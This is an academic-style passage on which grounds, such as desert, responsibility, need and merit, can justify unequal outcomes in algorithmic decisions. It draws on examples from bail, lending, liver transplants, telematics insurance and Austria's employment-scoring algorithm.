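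Moriarty (2005), in *The Epistemological Argument Against Desert*, addresses the practical objection that we can't tell how much of someone's conduct is due to genes and upbringing. He argues that justice matters enough, relative to efficiency, to make trying to measure this worthwhile, and he tries to construct a workable measure. Roemer's ranking of people within types is another attempt at such a measure, although it also credits people with any luck that the types leave out.

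Other philosophers deny that desert always requires responsibility. Feldman's example is a restaurant that serves spoiled food. The customers who fall ill deserve compensation, although they did nothing to cause their illness. Similarly, someone who has been insulted deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves care. These cases are convincing, but none of them shows that an unchosen advantage can make a person deserve more than others. The customers and the insulted person have a claim because someone else wronged them, and the child's claim could just as well rest on need.

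### Punishment and distribution

Many philosophers who reject desert as a basis for distributing income still think that criminals deserve punishment. Michael Sandel argues that Rawls's reasoning about income should rule out deserved punishment too, because nobody deserves a violent temper any more than a talent for mathematics.

Scheffler defends treating desert differently in punishment and in economic distribution. In his view, what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. This suits punishment, since we can usually judge whether someone committed a crime without looking at how everyone else behaved. Economic distribution is different because people's ability to produce depends on the work of others, the value of what they produce depends on how many others can do the same and on what people want, and one person's gain affects what is left for everyone else.

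Hurka replies that both kinds of desert have a comparative side. Suppose any sentence between one and two years would fit a certain crime. If one judge gives one year and another gives two, each offender gets a deserved sentence, but the difference between the sentences is still unjust. Luck also affects what punishment people deserve. If two people shoot at their intended victims and only one hits, the one who hits deserves the punishment for murder, and the other deserves the lesser punishment for attempted murder.

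Scheffler's three facts are a good reason to doubt that Priya deserves exactly €600, but a weaker reason to doubt that she and Quentin could deserve to split their pay three to two, because that claim already takes other people into account.

Moriarty (2003), in *Against the Asymmetry of Desert*, rejects four justifications for accepting desert in punishment but not in distribution. Moriarty (2013), in *Smilansky, Arneson, and the Asymmetry of Desert*, offers a partial justification based on consequences, but still thinks desert can play an important role in distribution. *What Does Desert Cost?* (2015) challenges the premise of this justification, that the costs of giving people what they deserve differ between punishment and distribution. Greenblum instead removes the asymmetry by arguing that the punishment people deserve depends on just institutions, as the pay they deserve does. He accepts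 that murder would be wrong even without laws, but denies it follows that murderers deserve to suffer.

### Can a prediction show desert?

Baumann and Heitz illustrate one choice of J by assuming that people who would repay a loan morally deserve it and people who would default do not. Applied to bail, the same reasoning implies that a defendant who would reoffend doesn't deserve release. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) find that using separation in bail decisions relies on this assumption. Separation compares defendants with the same true outcome, so it treats that outcome as a sign of what they deserve.

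The usual view of punishment is retributive. *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2018) describes retributive justice as punishing the guilty in proportion to their culpable wrongdoing, which requires both a wrongful act and ill will. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) explains that retributivists therefore object to basing punishment on risk. They think people lose the right to determine their own future only if they actually do something the law prohibits.

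Better predictions would not answer this objection, because even if a model were always right, the defendant would not yet have committed the crime. If the court detains him, he won't commit it, so he loses his freedom because of something he never does. One therefore can't reply that he is already someone who will commit the crime. An applicant whom a bank turns down never defaults either. If she had received the loan and defaulted because her factory closed, she would have done nothing wrong.

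Perhaps the basis of desert is something that already exists, such as a plan to commit a crime. A model could provide evidence of a plan, but a risk score is poor evidence of one. Suppose two defendants have identical records and intentions, but one has a higher score because he is 19 and the other is 45. The 19-year-old is no less deserving, even if his age makes him more likely to reoffend.

The claim that a person who would reoffend does not deserve release is therefore false in the ordinary sense of "deserve". Release before trial is not a reward that defendants must earn. A court may still have good reason to detain someone who is dangerous, just as health officials may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong. The reason is to protect other people, and the court should weigh that protection against the harm to someone who may be innocent.

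Some of the confusion comes from using the word more broadly. Yaghini and colleagues use "desert" for anything that justifies unequal outcomes. They showed participants pairs of invented defendants and asked which one deserved leniency more. Participants were told whether each defendant had reoffended, which a judge deciding on bail would not know. In this small study, participants also wanted to consider race, gender, age and criminal history when judging what defendants deserved and how decisions affected them. Yaghini and colleagues say that surveys like this can't settle moral questions, and the inclusion of race illustrates why.

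Statistical methods can provide evidence of desert when the unknown fact is about the past. A court doesn't know whether a defendant committed the crime, but he either did or did not. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) calls such a fact the moral ground truth and distinguishes it from recorded data such as arrests. A model that detects plagiarism or tax fraud estimates a fact of this kind. It can still be unfair to innocent people who resemble the guilty, but the fact it estimates could be a basis for desert.

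### Estimating a hidden deserved decision

Zhang and colleagues try to predict which decision a person deserves, rather than what the person will do, using records of decisions that may have been biased. Let D be the recorded decision and D* the deserved one, which nobody observes.

In one example, a bank computes a score from an applicant's income, debts and past late payments and approves the loan if the score is above a cut-off. D* is the decision this rule would give if the bank applied it faithfully. The actual decision, D, may differ because the applicant's race or gender influenced the staff.

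The method relies on three assumptions:

- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the chance of deserving approval is the same in every group.
- Bias runs in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an approval they don't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group misses one they do deserve.
- There is an auxiliary variable, a further fact about applicants that helps predict D* but does not affect how bias distorts the decision.

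To see what the auxiliary variable does, suppose an independent assessor rated each loan application strong or weak in a report the bank's staff never saw. Among otherwise similar applicants, 60% of those rated strong and 20% of those rated weak deserve a loan. The staff turn down half of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and approve a quarter of the undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

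| | Strong applications | Weak applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deserve approval (hidden) | 60% | 20% |
| Approved, disadvantaged group | 30% | 10% |
| Approved, advantaged group | 70% | 40% |

The records contain only the last two rows. In the disadvantaged group, bias halves both approval rates, so strong applications still succeed three times as often as weak ones, which must also be the ratio of the deserved rates. In the advantaged group, bias removes a quarter of the rejections in each column, so the rejection rates of 30% and 60% keep their true ratio of one to two. Only deserved approval rates of 60% and 20% fit both ratios. Without the assessor's ratings, there would be only one approval rate per group, which is too little to separate the deserved rate from the two kinds of bias.

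With d for the approval rate in the disadvantaged group, a for the rate in the advantaged group, and 1 and 0 for strong and weak applications, the general formula is

deserved rate for z = d_z × (a₁ − a₀) / [d₁ × (1 − a₀) − d₀ × (1 − a₁)], where z is 1 or 0.

For strong applications, this gives 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues measure unfairness by θ, the share of people whose recorded decision differs from the deserved one. The error rates for the four kinds of applicant are 30%, 10%, 10% and 20%, so if the four kinds are equally common, θ is the average, 17.5%.

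Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The auxiliary variable was résumé quality, which the experimenters had set as high or low but did not state on the résumé. The method gave an estimate of 1.61% for θ, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.36%.

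This figure is almost exactly half the gap in callbacks, as the assumptions imply. Every error either lowers the callback rate for Black-sounding names or raises the rate for White-sounding names, so the two groups' error rates add up to the gap. Since the groups are the same size and the names were assigned at random, the overall error rate is half the gap. The first two assumptions are therefore enough to calculate θ by dividing 3.2 by two.

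The method adds more by showing where the bias occurs. Undeserved callbacks for White-sounding names were close to zero almost everywhere. The estimated chance that a deserving applicant would lose a callback because of a Black-sounding name was also near zero for most résumés, but it was around 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200, nearly all of them applications for sales representative jobs. Of the résumés with Black-sounding names that the method would select for callbacks, a standard model trained on the recorded decisions would reject 65%, and a model that left out race would reject 34%.

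These estimates depend on the auxiliary variable, the résumé's quality label. Employers could learn about a résumé's quality only from its contents, such as honours or extra experience. If the analysis already accounts for everything they saw, the quality label adds no predictive information. If it doesn't, the label partly reflects features that employers saw but the analysis leaves out, and some employers may have discounted those features when the name sounded Black. That would violate the third assumption. In simulations where a tenth of the relevant decisions were distorted in the direction the second assumption rules out, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true θ only about 84% of the time.

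### Desert or a decision without group bias?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a coin flip would satisfy their first assumption, since it gives every group the same chance, but can't represent what people deserve. The third assumption excludes a pure coin flip because it requires that something help predict D*, but that predictor doesn't have to be morally relevant. If a bank favoured applicants with a certain star sign in every group, D* could include that preference, and the method would treat it as part of what applicants deserve.

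In the loan example, D* is what the bank's rule would give, so it is closer to entitlement than to desert. The rule is also meant to reflect the risk of default, a prediction about something the applicant hasn't done. The difference is even clearer in the résumé experiment, where the applicants did not exist and so had made no effort and deserved nothing. The method estimates whether an employer would have called them back if the name had made no difference.

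An extension of the method lets the decision-maker set in advance how much extra support a disadvantaged group should get, and counts that support as part of D*. Zhang and colleagues cite Rawls's difference principle as a possible reason for it. There may be good reasons for such support, but Rawls offered the principle as an alternative to distributing by desert, and did not think the worst-off deserve more in the sense at issue here.

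D* is better described as the decision without group bias. Estimating it is useful, especially when the only available records come from biased decisions, but someone must still choose which basis the decision should reward. Suppose the fruit cooperative gave bonuses to the pickers with the most crates but sometimes withheld them from members of one group. With a suitable auxiliary variable, the method could estimate who would have received a bonus without that bias. It could not show that Quentin deserved a bonus for his 50 hours, because the cooperative ignored hours in every group.

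## Responsibility as the ground

Suppose Quentin leaves the fruit cooperative to write poetry and earns half as much. Writing poetry isn't wrong, so few people would say he deserves to be poor. But the remaining pickers can reasonably refuse to make up the difference, because he knew what poets earn and could have gone on picking fruit. They hold him responsible for the cost of his choice without judging him good or bad.

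Responsibility and desert can conflict. If Rosa gives up half her working hours to look after her sick mother, many people would think she deserves more than before. But she chose to work less, and a rule based only on choice would leave her with the loss. When responsibility is the ground, J depends on what people chose, even if their choices were admirable.

### Where choice ends and luck begins

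Luck egalitarians base their theory of justice on responsibility. Its central claim, according to Brouwer and Kloeg (2024) in *Luck egalitarianism*, is that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own. They trace the theory to two articles that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin published in 1981. Elford (2018) recalls a remark that Dworkin had helped egalitarians by borrowing their right-wing opponents' best idea, that people are responsible for their choices. Luck egalitarians don't have to insist on equality between prudent people and reckless ones, which would seem unfair.

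Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, as when someone buys shares and the price falls. Brute luck is how other risks turn out, as when a meteorite hits someone. Insurance links the two, because a person who could have insured against blindness but decided not to has taken a gamble. In Dworkin's view, society should compensate people for bad brute luck but may leave them with the losses from their gambles.

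G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson developed rival versions. According to Knight's survey of the theory, the early versions differ over how to define brute luck and what counts as an advantage. Cohen's example is Paul, who loves photography and can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul did not choose his taste, but Dworkin would still give him nothing extra, because he thinks people should bear the cost of tastes they are glad to have. Arneson originally wanted to equalise people's opportunities for welfare, so Paul would have a claim if he couldn't help preferring photography. Cohen agreed about Paul but thought that welfare was not all that mattered, because a man who can't walk has a claim to a wheelchair even if he is more cheerful than most people.

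| Version | Unchosen expensive taste | Few marketable talents | Loss from a deliberate gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dworkin | No compensation, unless the person would rather not have the taste | As much as people would have insured for if they hadn't known what their talents would earn | No compensation if the person could have insured |
| Arneson's original version | Compensation | Compensation if it reduces the opportunity for welfare | No compensation if the person started with equally good options |
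| Cohen | Compensation | Compensation | Less compensation the more genuine the choice was |

These differences affect who would get a place in the city's programme for people in financial trouble. An applicant whose factory closed has had bad brute luck on every version. An applicant with gambling debts seems to have had bad option luck. But if he is addicted and wishes he weren't, Dworkin would regard the craving as part of his circumstances, and Cohen would doubt that his bets were fully genuine choices. The city couldn't tell from a record of his debts whether he was addicted in this way.

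### Drinking and liver transplants

Even when a choice is genuine, someone must decide how severe its consequences should be for the person who made it. Brouwer and Kloeg say that luck egalitarians need a "principle of stakes" for this. In liver transplantation, the patient's life is at stake.

Alcohol-related disease had become the leading reason for liver transplants in the United States by 2019, according to Salon (2019). Many US transplant programmes require these patients to stay sober for six months before joining the waiting list. KFF Health News' *6 Months to Live or Die* describes this as an informal policy dating from the 1980s. It tells of a man whose doctors said only a transplant could save him, but who had not been sober long enough to qualify.

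The American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD) endorsed the rule in a 1997 joint report for two reasons. Six months without alcohol gives the liver time to recover and patients a chance to show that they can stay sober. The first reason concerns need, since a patient whose liver recovers doesn't need a new one. The second concerns how much good the transplant will do. Neither reason depends on patients being responsible for their illness, but AASLD accepts that for many patients the rule came to work as a punishment.

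The rule is also a crude way to predict relapse. Transplant programmes defended it with studies in which about 30% of patients who had not completed the six months eventually relapsed after their transplant. A programme that turned away 100 such patients would be turning away about 70 who would not have relapsed.

British Columbia's programme dropped the requirement in May 2019 and began assessing patients individually. About the same proportion of patients relapsed as before, though they did so sooner. Women's share of referrals rose from 32% to 40%, and First Nations patients' share rose from 4.6% to 13.8%. Other changes over the same years may have contributed, but the old rule seems to have discouraged doctors from referring some groups more than others.

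Practice still varies. Australian treatment guidelines have described six months of abstinence as mandatory, according to Alcohol Treatment Guidelines' *Liver Transplantation for Decompensated Alcohol-Related Chronic Liver Disease*. The United States has no national rule, and a researcher told Salon that a patient's life can depend on the attitudes of local doctors. In the American Society of Transplantation's *Additional Q&A from January 15, 2026 PSECOP Ethics Webinar* (2026), a questioner said their centre was struggling to decide whether to exclude people who had kept drinking after diagnosis.

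If responsibility were the ground, six months of sobriety would be the wrong test, because the drinking that caused the disease would already have happened. A hospital would also have to treat drinkers the same way as people who damaged their livers through other choices, such as injecting drugs. And it would have to explain why only the drinkers who fall ill should be penalized, since two people can drink the same amount for the same number of years and, through brute luck, only one may get liver disease.

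A luck egalitarian can reply that society should charge people for taking the risk, not for falling ill. Suppose 1,000 people drink equally heavily and 50 of them need treatment costing €200,000 each. An alcohol tax that collects €10,000 from each drinker over their lifetime covers the whole €10 million. The 50 who fall ill have already paid for their risk, so penalising them at the hospital would charge them twice.

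A tax works for treatments that money can buy, but it can't supply more livers, so a patient who never drank may die because a drinker got the organ. She can object that she is bearing the consequences of someone else's choice. Her objection is the best argument for giving responsibility some weight in allocating organs, but it requires evidence that the drinker really had a choice, and addiction makes that doubtful.

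### Insurance priced by monitored driving

Responsibility seems a better ground for unequal treatment in car insurance, where the stakes are usually financial and insurers can now observe how people drive. According to Consumer Reports, monitoring programmes, known as telematics, use a phone app or a device in the car to record speed, braking, phone use and the time of day. The United Kingdom had about 1.66 million telematics policies in 2022, according to Clyde & Co's *The Chartered Insurance Institute launches telematics consultation following inquest* (2026).

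Older ways of setting premiums often have little to do with choice. *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Dutch insurers charged people more if their house number included a letter, such as 10A. Consumer advocates have noted that monitoring could replace unfair pricing based on socio-economic traits, although the Consumer Federation of America (2021) also warns that insurers' use of monitoring programmes raises its own concerns.

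One difficulty is that data on how people drive reflect both their choices and their circumstances. Suppose a careful driver costs an insurer €500 a year in claims, harsh braking and speeding add €150, and driving late at night adds €200. If the insurer charges everyone their expected cost, a nurse who drives carefully to night shifts pays €700, while a reckless driver who goes out only by day pays €650.

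The insurer could charge for driving style and spread the cost of night driving across all customers. If 10 out of 100 customers drive at night, this adds €20 to each premium. The nurse then pays €520 and the reckless driver €670, and the insurer collects the same total. Baumann draws a similar distinction between "chance solidarity", in which people share random losses, and "risk solidarity", in which people at low risk also help to pay for people at high risk. Responsibility supports risk solidarity for risks that people can't reasonably avoid.

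This solution has two problems. Some of those 10 customers are driving home from bars and will get the same subsidy as the nurse. A competitor could also offer careful daytime drivers a premium of €500 and leave the first insurer with everyone else, so the arrangement may last only if regulators impose it on the whole market.

For more than 35 years, California has barred insurers from basing prices on monitored behaviour. In July 2026, its legislature was considering a bill, AB 311, that would allow voluntary programmes, according to PTOLEMUS's *The biggest UBI regulation of the decade may arrive in California* (2026). In the European Union, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues find that data protection law may limit what insurers collect but does not ban such pricing, and that most of the AI Act's insurance rules cover only health and life policies.

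The British consultation followed an inquest that raised doubts about how clearly insurers and brokers explain the safety aspects of monitoring to young drivers and their families. Clear explanations also matter for responsibility, because a driver who doesn't know what the device records can't easily be said to have chosen the resulting premium.

### Abandoning the imprudent and insulting the unlucky

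Anderson (1999) argues in *What is the Point of Equality?* that luck egalitarians treat both the imprudent and the unlucky badly. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Because he could have bought insurance, his injuries count as bad option luck, and an ambulance crew that applied the theory strictly would leave him to die.

Christiano (1999) replies that luck egalitarians need not accept her description of their view. They could, for example, hold that being responsible for an outcome doesn't mean having to bear its consequences without limit. The driver could be fined and made to pay for the other car without losing his right to an ambulance. This is convincing, but the limit rests on the driver's need, or on the thought that nobody deserves such a terrible outcome, rather than on responsibility.

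Anderson's other complaint concerns the people luck egalitarians would help. She imagines a government board sending cheques to untalented people with a letter explaining that others place little value on what they can produce. Such help expresses pity and implies that its recipients are inferior. Her alternative, democratic equality, would guarantee everyone what they need to live as an equal citizen, whatever caused them to lack it. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* notes a gap in this alternative, since some people with terminal conditions could not live as social equals even with medical care. The course notes suggest that there are humanitarian reasons, unrelated to equality, to care for them.

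A luck egalitarian government could avoid the letter by topping up all low wages through the tax system. But this reply helps less when a decision system has to sort individuals. If applicants get more support for lacking talent than for lacking motivation, the database has to record which of the two each applicant lacks.

Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that fairness and respect would conflict even in an ideal egalitarian society. When jobs are plentiful, someone who claims support because they can't find work has to convince officials that nobody wants their skills. They may have to admit this to themselves for the first time. Wolff thought this shameful revelation would undermine their self-respect.

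Firth (2013) disputes this in *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?*, arguing that people in an ideal egalitarian society would not measure anyone's worth by their marketable talents and so would have nothing to be ashamed of. That may answer Wolff's claim about an ideal society, but existing agencies deal with people who do feel ashamed. Using official records spares applicants an awkward interview, as it did in Allegheny County, but they may still learn from the decision that a computer has classified them as unemployable or irresponsible.

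### Free will, fresh starts and other reasons

A more radical objection is that nobody is responsible for anything. Rawls argued that the character needed to make an effort depends largely on upbringing, and this point can be extended to every choice. *Moral Luck* (Nelkin, 2025) describes the puzzle that we seem right to judge people for things that depend significantly on factors beyond their control.

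Cohen accepted that his theory depends on whether people make genuine choices. If they don't, all disadvantage is bad luck and luck egalitarians should want equality of outcome. Others hold that people are responsible if they understood their options and could respond to reasons, whatever ultimately caused their characters. On this view, a driver who speeds out of impatience is responsible, but one who speeds because of a first, unforeseeable seizure is not.

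A sceptic about free will could still support higher premiums for speeding on the grounds that they prevent crashes. Drivers in monitoring programmes reduced speeding, harsh braking and rapid acceleration by 11% to 25%, according to research cited in IA Magazine's *How Telematics Continues to Transform the Auto Market*. But an insurer relying on this justification would have no reason to charge more to people whose behaviour the premium can't change.

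The economist Marc Fleurbaey accepts that people make choices but questions whether they must bear the consequences for life. In *Freedom with Forgiveness* (2005), he defends giving a fresh start to people who sincerely regret what they chose. Suppose two 20-year-olds each inherit €100,000. One saves it, while the other spends it by 30 and regrets it. A fresh start would give the spender some of the options he would have had if he had saved. Fleurbaey thinks this extends freedom, because people who can change their minds are freer than people who are bound by their earlier choices.

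The saver may object to being taxed to pay for the fresh start. People might also pretend to have regrets, or spend more freely if they expected to be forgiven. A limit on the size or number of fresh starts would reduce both problems. Rules that remove old defaults from credit records are a modest form of fresh start, and they don't require lenders to find out whether borrowers regret their choices.

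Pluralists keep responsibility but treat it as one reason among several. Arneson later replaced equal opportunity for welfare with a version of the priority view that gives less weight to benefits for people who are responsible for being badly off. Suppose two patients need a liver and are otherwise equally badly off, but one is a drinker and the hospital discounts the benefit to that patient by a fifth. If a transplant would give the drinker 10 more years, the hospital counts them as 8, so the drinker would get the liver ahead of a non-drinker who would gain 7 years but not ahead of one who would gain 9. If there were two livers, both patients would get one.

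This avoids abandoning anyone merely for being imprudent. But the hospital has to defend a discount of a fifth, since a discount of a half would produce very different decisions. It also has to be confident that the drinker is responsible at all.

### Do people think control matters?

If most people were luck egalitarians, they would object to decisions based on features that nobody can control. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of this, which asked 576 people in the United States whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. Among participants recruited from an online labour platform, 94% approved of using a defendant's own criminal history and 68% approved of using substance abuse, but only 26% approved of using the criminal history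 of family and friends.

A concern with responsibility may not explain that, because even fewer people, 21%, approved of using education and behaviour at school, which defendants presumably had more control over than their relatives' crimes. Participants also rated each feature on eight properties, using seven-point scales. Each extra point for whether a person could change the feature by choice multiplied the odds of calling it fair by 1.18, while each extra point for relevance multiplied them by 2.47. Moving from the bottom of the control scale to the top therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.7, only slightly more than one point of relevance did.

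Participants disagreed widely about which features people can control. But Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single model could predict a participant's fairness judgment about 87% of the time from that participant's ratings of the eight properties. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the facts rather than how to reason from them.

Later studies mostly found that control mattered even less. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, surveyed 2,157 people about six kinds of decision, including loans, insurance and hospital resources. With some exceptions, people's views on whether a feature made the decision more accurate predicted their verdict better than any combination of seven other properties, including control.

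Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, found in a pilot survey of 50 people that a feature's fairness rating rose by about 0.9 points for each point of relevance but hardly changed with people's control over it. They then told 1,404 online workers that an algorithm had decided whether to hire them to label pictures of dogs. When rejected workers knew how accurate the algorithms were, they preferred those that used eyesight and age to one that used only task performance. But workers whose own eyesight or other unchosen features counted against them were more negative than average about using those features.

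The Dutch insurance survey by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, with 999 respondents, seems to offer more support for responsibility. People found a practice fairer the more they thought customers could influence the premium, and perceived influence accounted for 54% of the variation in fairness ratings. But how logical they found the practice accounted for 84%. The two factors overlap, since driving style is both controllable and obviously related to accidents, so the 54% is not the effect of control alone. Respondents rated monitored driving slightly fairer than neutral but objected to a life insurance discount for walking 10,000 steps a day. The researchers suggest that respondents may have been thinking of people with painful legs or busy schedules.

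Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 US adults for their reasons, which help to explain these results. Half thought it fair for car insurers to use data on how people drive, but only about 30% thought it fair to use data on when or where they drive. Many objected that the data put different kinds of people in one category. One respondent wrote that someone on the road at night might "work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Others pointed out that medical bills can ruin a credit score and that rising rents can force people to move.

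So people may care whether a person had control without caring much whether a feature is controllable in general. Anyone can choose to drive at night, but the respondents wanted to know whether a particular driver had a reasonable alternative. The other surveys mostly asked about whole features and about which facts may go into a prediction, where people naturally look for relevance, so they are weaker evidence about who should bear the consequences of a choice.

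### When responsibility becomes blame for bad luck

Suppose a welfare agency automatically cuts the payments of anyone who misses an appointment. It has 1,000 female and 1,000 male claimants, and 100 in each group miss one. Of these, 50 women and 20 men are ill or looking after a relative, and the rest have no good reason.

If J means missing an appointment, the rule treats the groups equally. But illness is not a choice, and a person with a sick child may have had no acceptable alternative. If J means missing an appointment without a good reason, 950 women and 920 men have done nothing to justify a cut. The agency cuts payments to 50 of those women (5.3%) and 20 of those men (2.2%), so blameless women are more than twice as likely as blameless men to lose money.

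The agency could ask claimants for their reasons before it cuts anything. Its reliance on responsibility would then be defensible if claimants knew the rule, could reasonably have kept the appointment and would lose an amount in proportion to the trouble they caused. A small deduction for the cost of a wasted appointment could meet these conditions, but stopping someone's rent money could not, because eviction is far too severe a penalty for missing a meeting.

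Asking for reasons brings back Wolff's problem, since some claimants would rather lose money than tell an official about a miscarriage or a relative's addiction. The agency can reduce the problem by excusing the first missed appointment without asking why. This will also excuse a few people who just stayed in bed, and the agency will have to accept that to avoid humiliating the others.

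## Choosing and combining grounds for a given decision

Need, merit, desert and responsibility can each justify unequal benefits, but none suits every decision. An orchestra that hired violinists by need would play badly, and sick people would die if a hospital admitted patients by merit. Anyone designing a decision system therefore has to work out which ground fits the decision and, often, how to combine several.

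### Purpose, relationship and the cost of errors

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that how a good should be distributed depends on what it means to the people who share it. Medical care exists to treat illness, so it should go to the sick. Public offices carry duties to other people, so they should go to those who can perform them. Walzer thought injustice typically arises when success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when rich people get better medical care or a minister's relatives get government jobs. His argument is a useful check on automated decisions. If a hospital's scheduling system moved patients up the queue for having good credit, money would influence access to care that should depend on illness.

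Walzer's approach works less well when people disagree about what a good is for. A university place can be a prize for hard work at school, which suggests desert; training for a profession, which suggests merit; or a way out of poverty, which suggests need. Shared meanings can also be unjust. Walzer accepted that a caste society might be just by its members' own standards, and Ronald Dworkin objected that a theory of justice should be able to criticise a society's conventions.

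David Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) that the right ground depends on how the people involved are related. Members of a community based on solidarity, such as a family, owe one another help according to need. People who cooperate in a joint enterprise, such as a firm, should be rewarded for what they contribute. Citizens have equal status, so they should have equal rights. A parent might therefore give €1,000 to the child who is ill, while a firm might give the same sum from its profits to the partner who brought in the most business.

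Many automated decisions involve several of these relationships at once. A public employment service spends fellow citizens' taxes, may run an insurance scheme that jobseekers have paid into, and often deals with people in serious trouble. Under Miller's pairings, equality, desert and need would then all apply. A bank and a loan applicant, however, are usually strangers making a deal, and none of the three relationships describes them well.

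The choice of ground can also depend on whom the system's mistakes harm. If a hospital hires a bad surgeon, the mistake harms patients, who had no part in the competition for the job. If a night shelter turns away someone who has nowhere to go, that person may freeze, whereas if it admits someone who could have stayed with a friend, it loses a bed for one night. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to select by merit. When errors mainly harm people who are wrongly refused, that is a reason to select by need and to accept weaker evidence of it.

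Existing practice is a less reliable guide. *From fair predictions to just decisions* uses the social theorist Jon Elster's term "local justice" for the rules that hospitals, agencies and other fairly independent institutions develop for distributing their own goods. These rules differ even between services that deal with urgent need. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Street-Level AI* that US homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, while medical triage often puts first the patients who will improve most. They attribute such rules to social and political processes and don't think any of them is inherent in the service.

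Shortages sometimes result from a choice. For example, a government could pay for more training places by spending less on something else. When a shortage is avoidable, people who miss out can reasonably ask why there are so few places, whichever ground was used to allocate them.

### Four claims to a flute

In *Rawlsian equity*, Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) retell an old puzzle about which of four children should get a flute. Each child appeals to a different principle.

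| Child's claim | Principle | Closest ground | Where institutions use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She repaired the flute | Reward | Desert | Assigning offices by seniority |
| Her parent owned it | Prior rights | None of the four (an entitlement) | Kidney exchange, where patients have a claim to their own donor's kidney |
| She can play it | Fitness | Merit | College admission by test scores |
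| She has far fewer toys than the others | Compensation | Need, loosely | Public housing and dormitory rooms |

If a school bought the flute for its orchestra, the flutist should get it because that is what the flute is for, but considering its purpose doesn't help if it just turned up in an attic. The fourth child's claim is weaker than a claim of strict need, because having few toys doesn't mean she would be harmed without the flute.

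Ekici and colleagues choose among the principles by elimination. New students haven't helped build their dormitory, don't own a room in it, and none is better than another at living there. That rules out reward, prior rights and fitness, and leaves compensation. Ekici and colleagues say the same of families applying for public housing. The argument is convincing for dormitories but less so for housing, because a housing office can usually find out who is ill, overcrowded or homeless. It therefore has much better evidence of need than Ekici and colleagues' model assumes.

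In the model, the authority knows only how each person ranks the available options. Let i and j be two people and o the option that j received. Then i has a justified complaint if she prefers o to what she got and

rank of o for i > rank of o for j,

where a first choice has rank 1. Suppose a flat is Ida's fourth choice and Jon's second. If Jon gets it and Ida ends up with her fifth choice, her complaint is justified, because she couldn't get even her fourth choice while he got his second. A lottery or waiting time settles ties.

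Ekici and colleagues prove that an allocation without justified complaints always exists. But people can sometimes get a better option by lying about their preferences, and there may be another allocation that is better for some people and worse for nobody. The person who did worst may also have no justified complaint. If Ida gets her fifth choice and Jon gets a flat that she ranks first and he ranks second, her complaint isn't justified, because he ranks the flat lower than she does. Ranks are also a poor measure of hardship, since one family's fourth choice may be comfortable while another's is too far from the hospital where their child has dialysis.

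### One training place, several principles

Kuppler and colleagues illustrate five principles of justice with support programmes for jobseekers. If an employment service has one training place left and three applicants, the choice of principle can determine who gets it.

| Applicant | Years worked | Savings | Chance of a job without training | With training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena | 30 | €20,000 | 80% | 85% |
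| Milan | 6 | €1,500 | 45% | 70% |
| Nora | 3 | None | 15% | 25% |

The next table adds efficiency to their five.

| Principle | What the service looks at | Who gets the place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality | Whether everyone is eventually served equally | Whoever's turn it is |
| Desert | Past contribution to public welfare | Lena |
| Threshold view | Resources below a minimum, here €2,000 | Milan or Nora |
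| Priority | Degree of hardship | Nora, unless Milan's larger gain outweighs it |
| Equality of opportunity | Equal chances for the equally eligible | Depends on who is eligible |
| Efficiency | Gain in the chance of a job | Milan |

Some of these principles are less definite than they seem. Kuppler and colleagues define equality as minimising inequality in people's total resources, which would favour Nora, but their example is serving all jobseekers equally, which would leave the applicants' existing inequalities in place. They also say that desert might favour historically marginalised groups instead of past contributors. This is closer to compensating people for a wrong than to rewarding them, and it could easily change who gets the place. A decision-maker can't use equality of opportunity to select anyone without first using another principle to determine who is eligible.

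Lena's claim to the training seems the weakest, because she will probably find a job anyway and refusing her does little harm. But if the service also pays unemployment benefit, her 30 years of contributions are a good reason to pay her more. One agency can allocate the benefit by desert and the training by need or efficiency, because the two have different purposes. Choosing between Milan and Nora is harder, and depends on how much priority the worst-off should have over those who would gain more.

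### Austria's employment algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to introduce its scoring algorithm nationwide in January 2021. According to a judgment by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the algorithm estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs were age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. Jobseekers then fell into groups with high, medium or low chances.

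The AMS wanted most support to go to the middle group so that it could allocate support more efficiently, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. In the example, that would favour Milan. The usual reasoning is that people like Lena will find work without help and people like Nora won't find it even with help.

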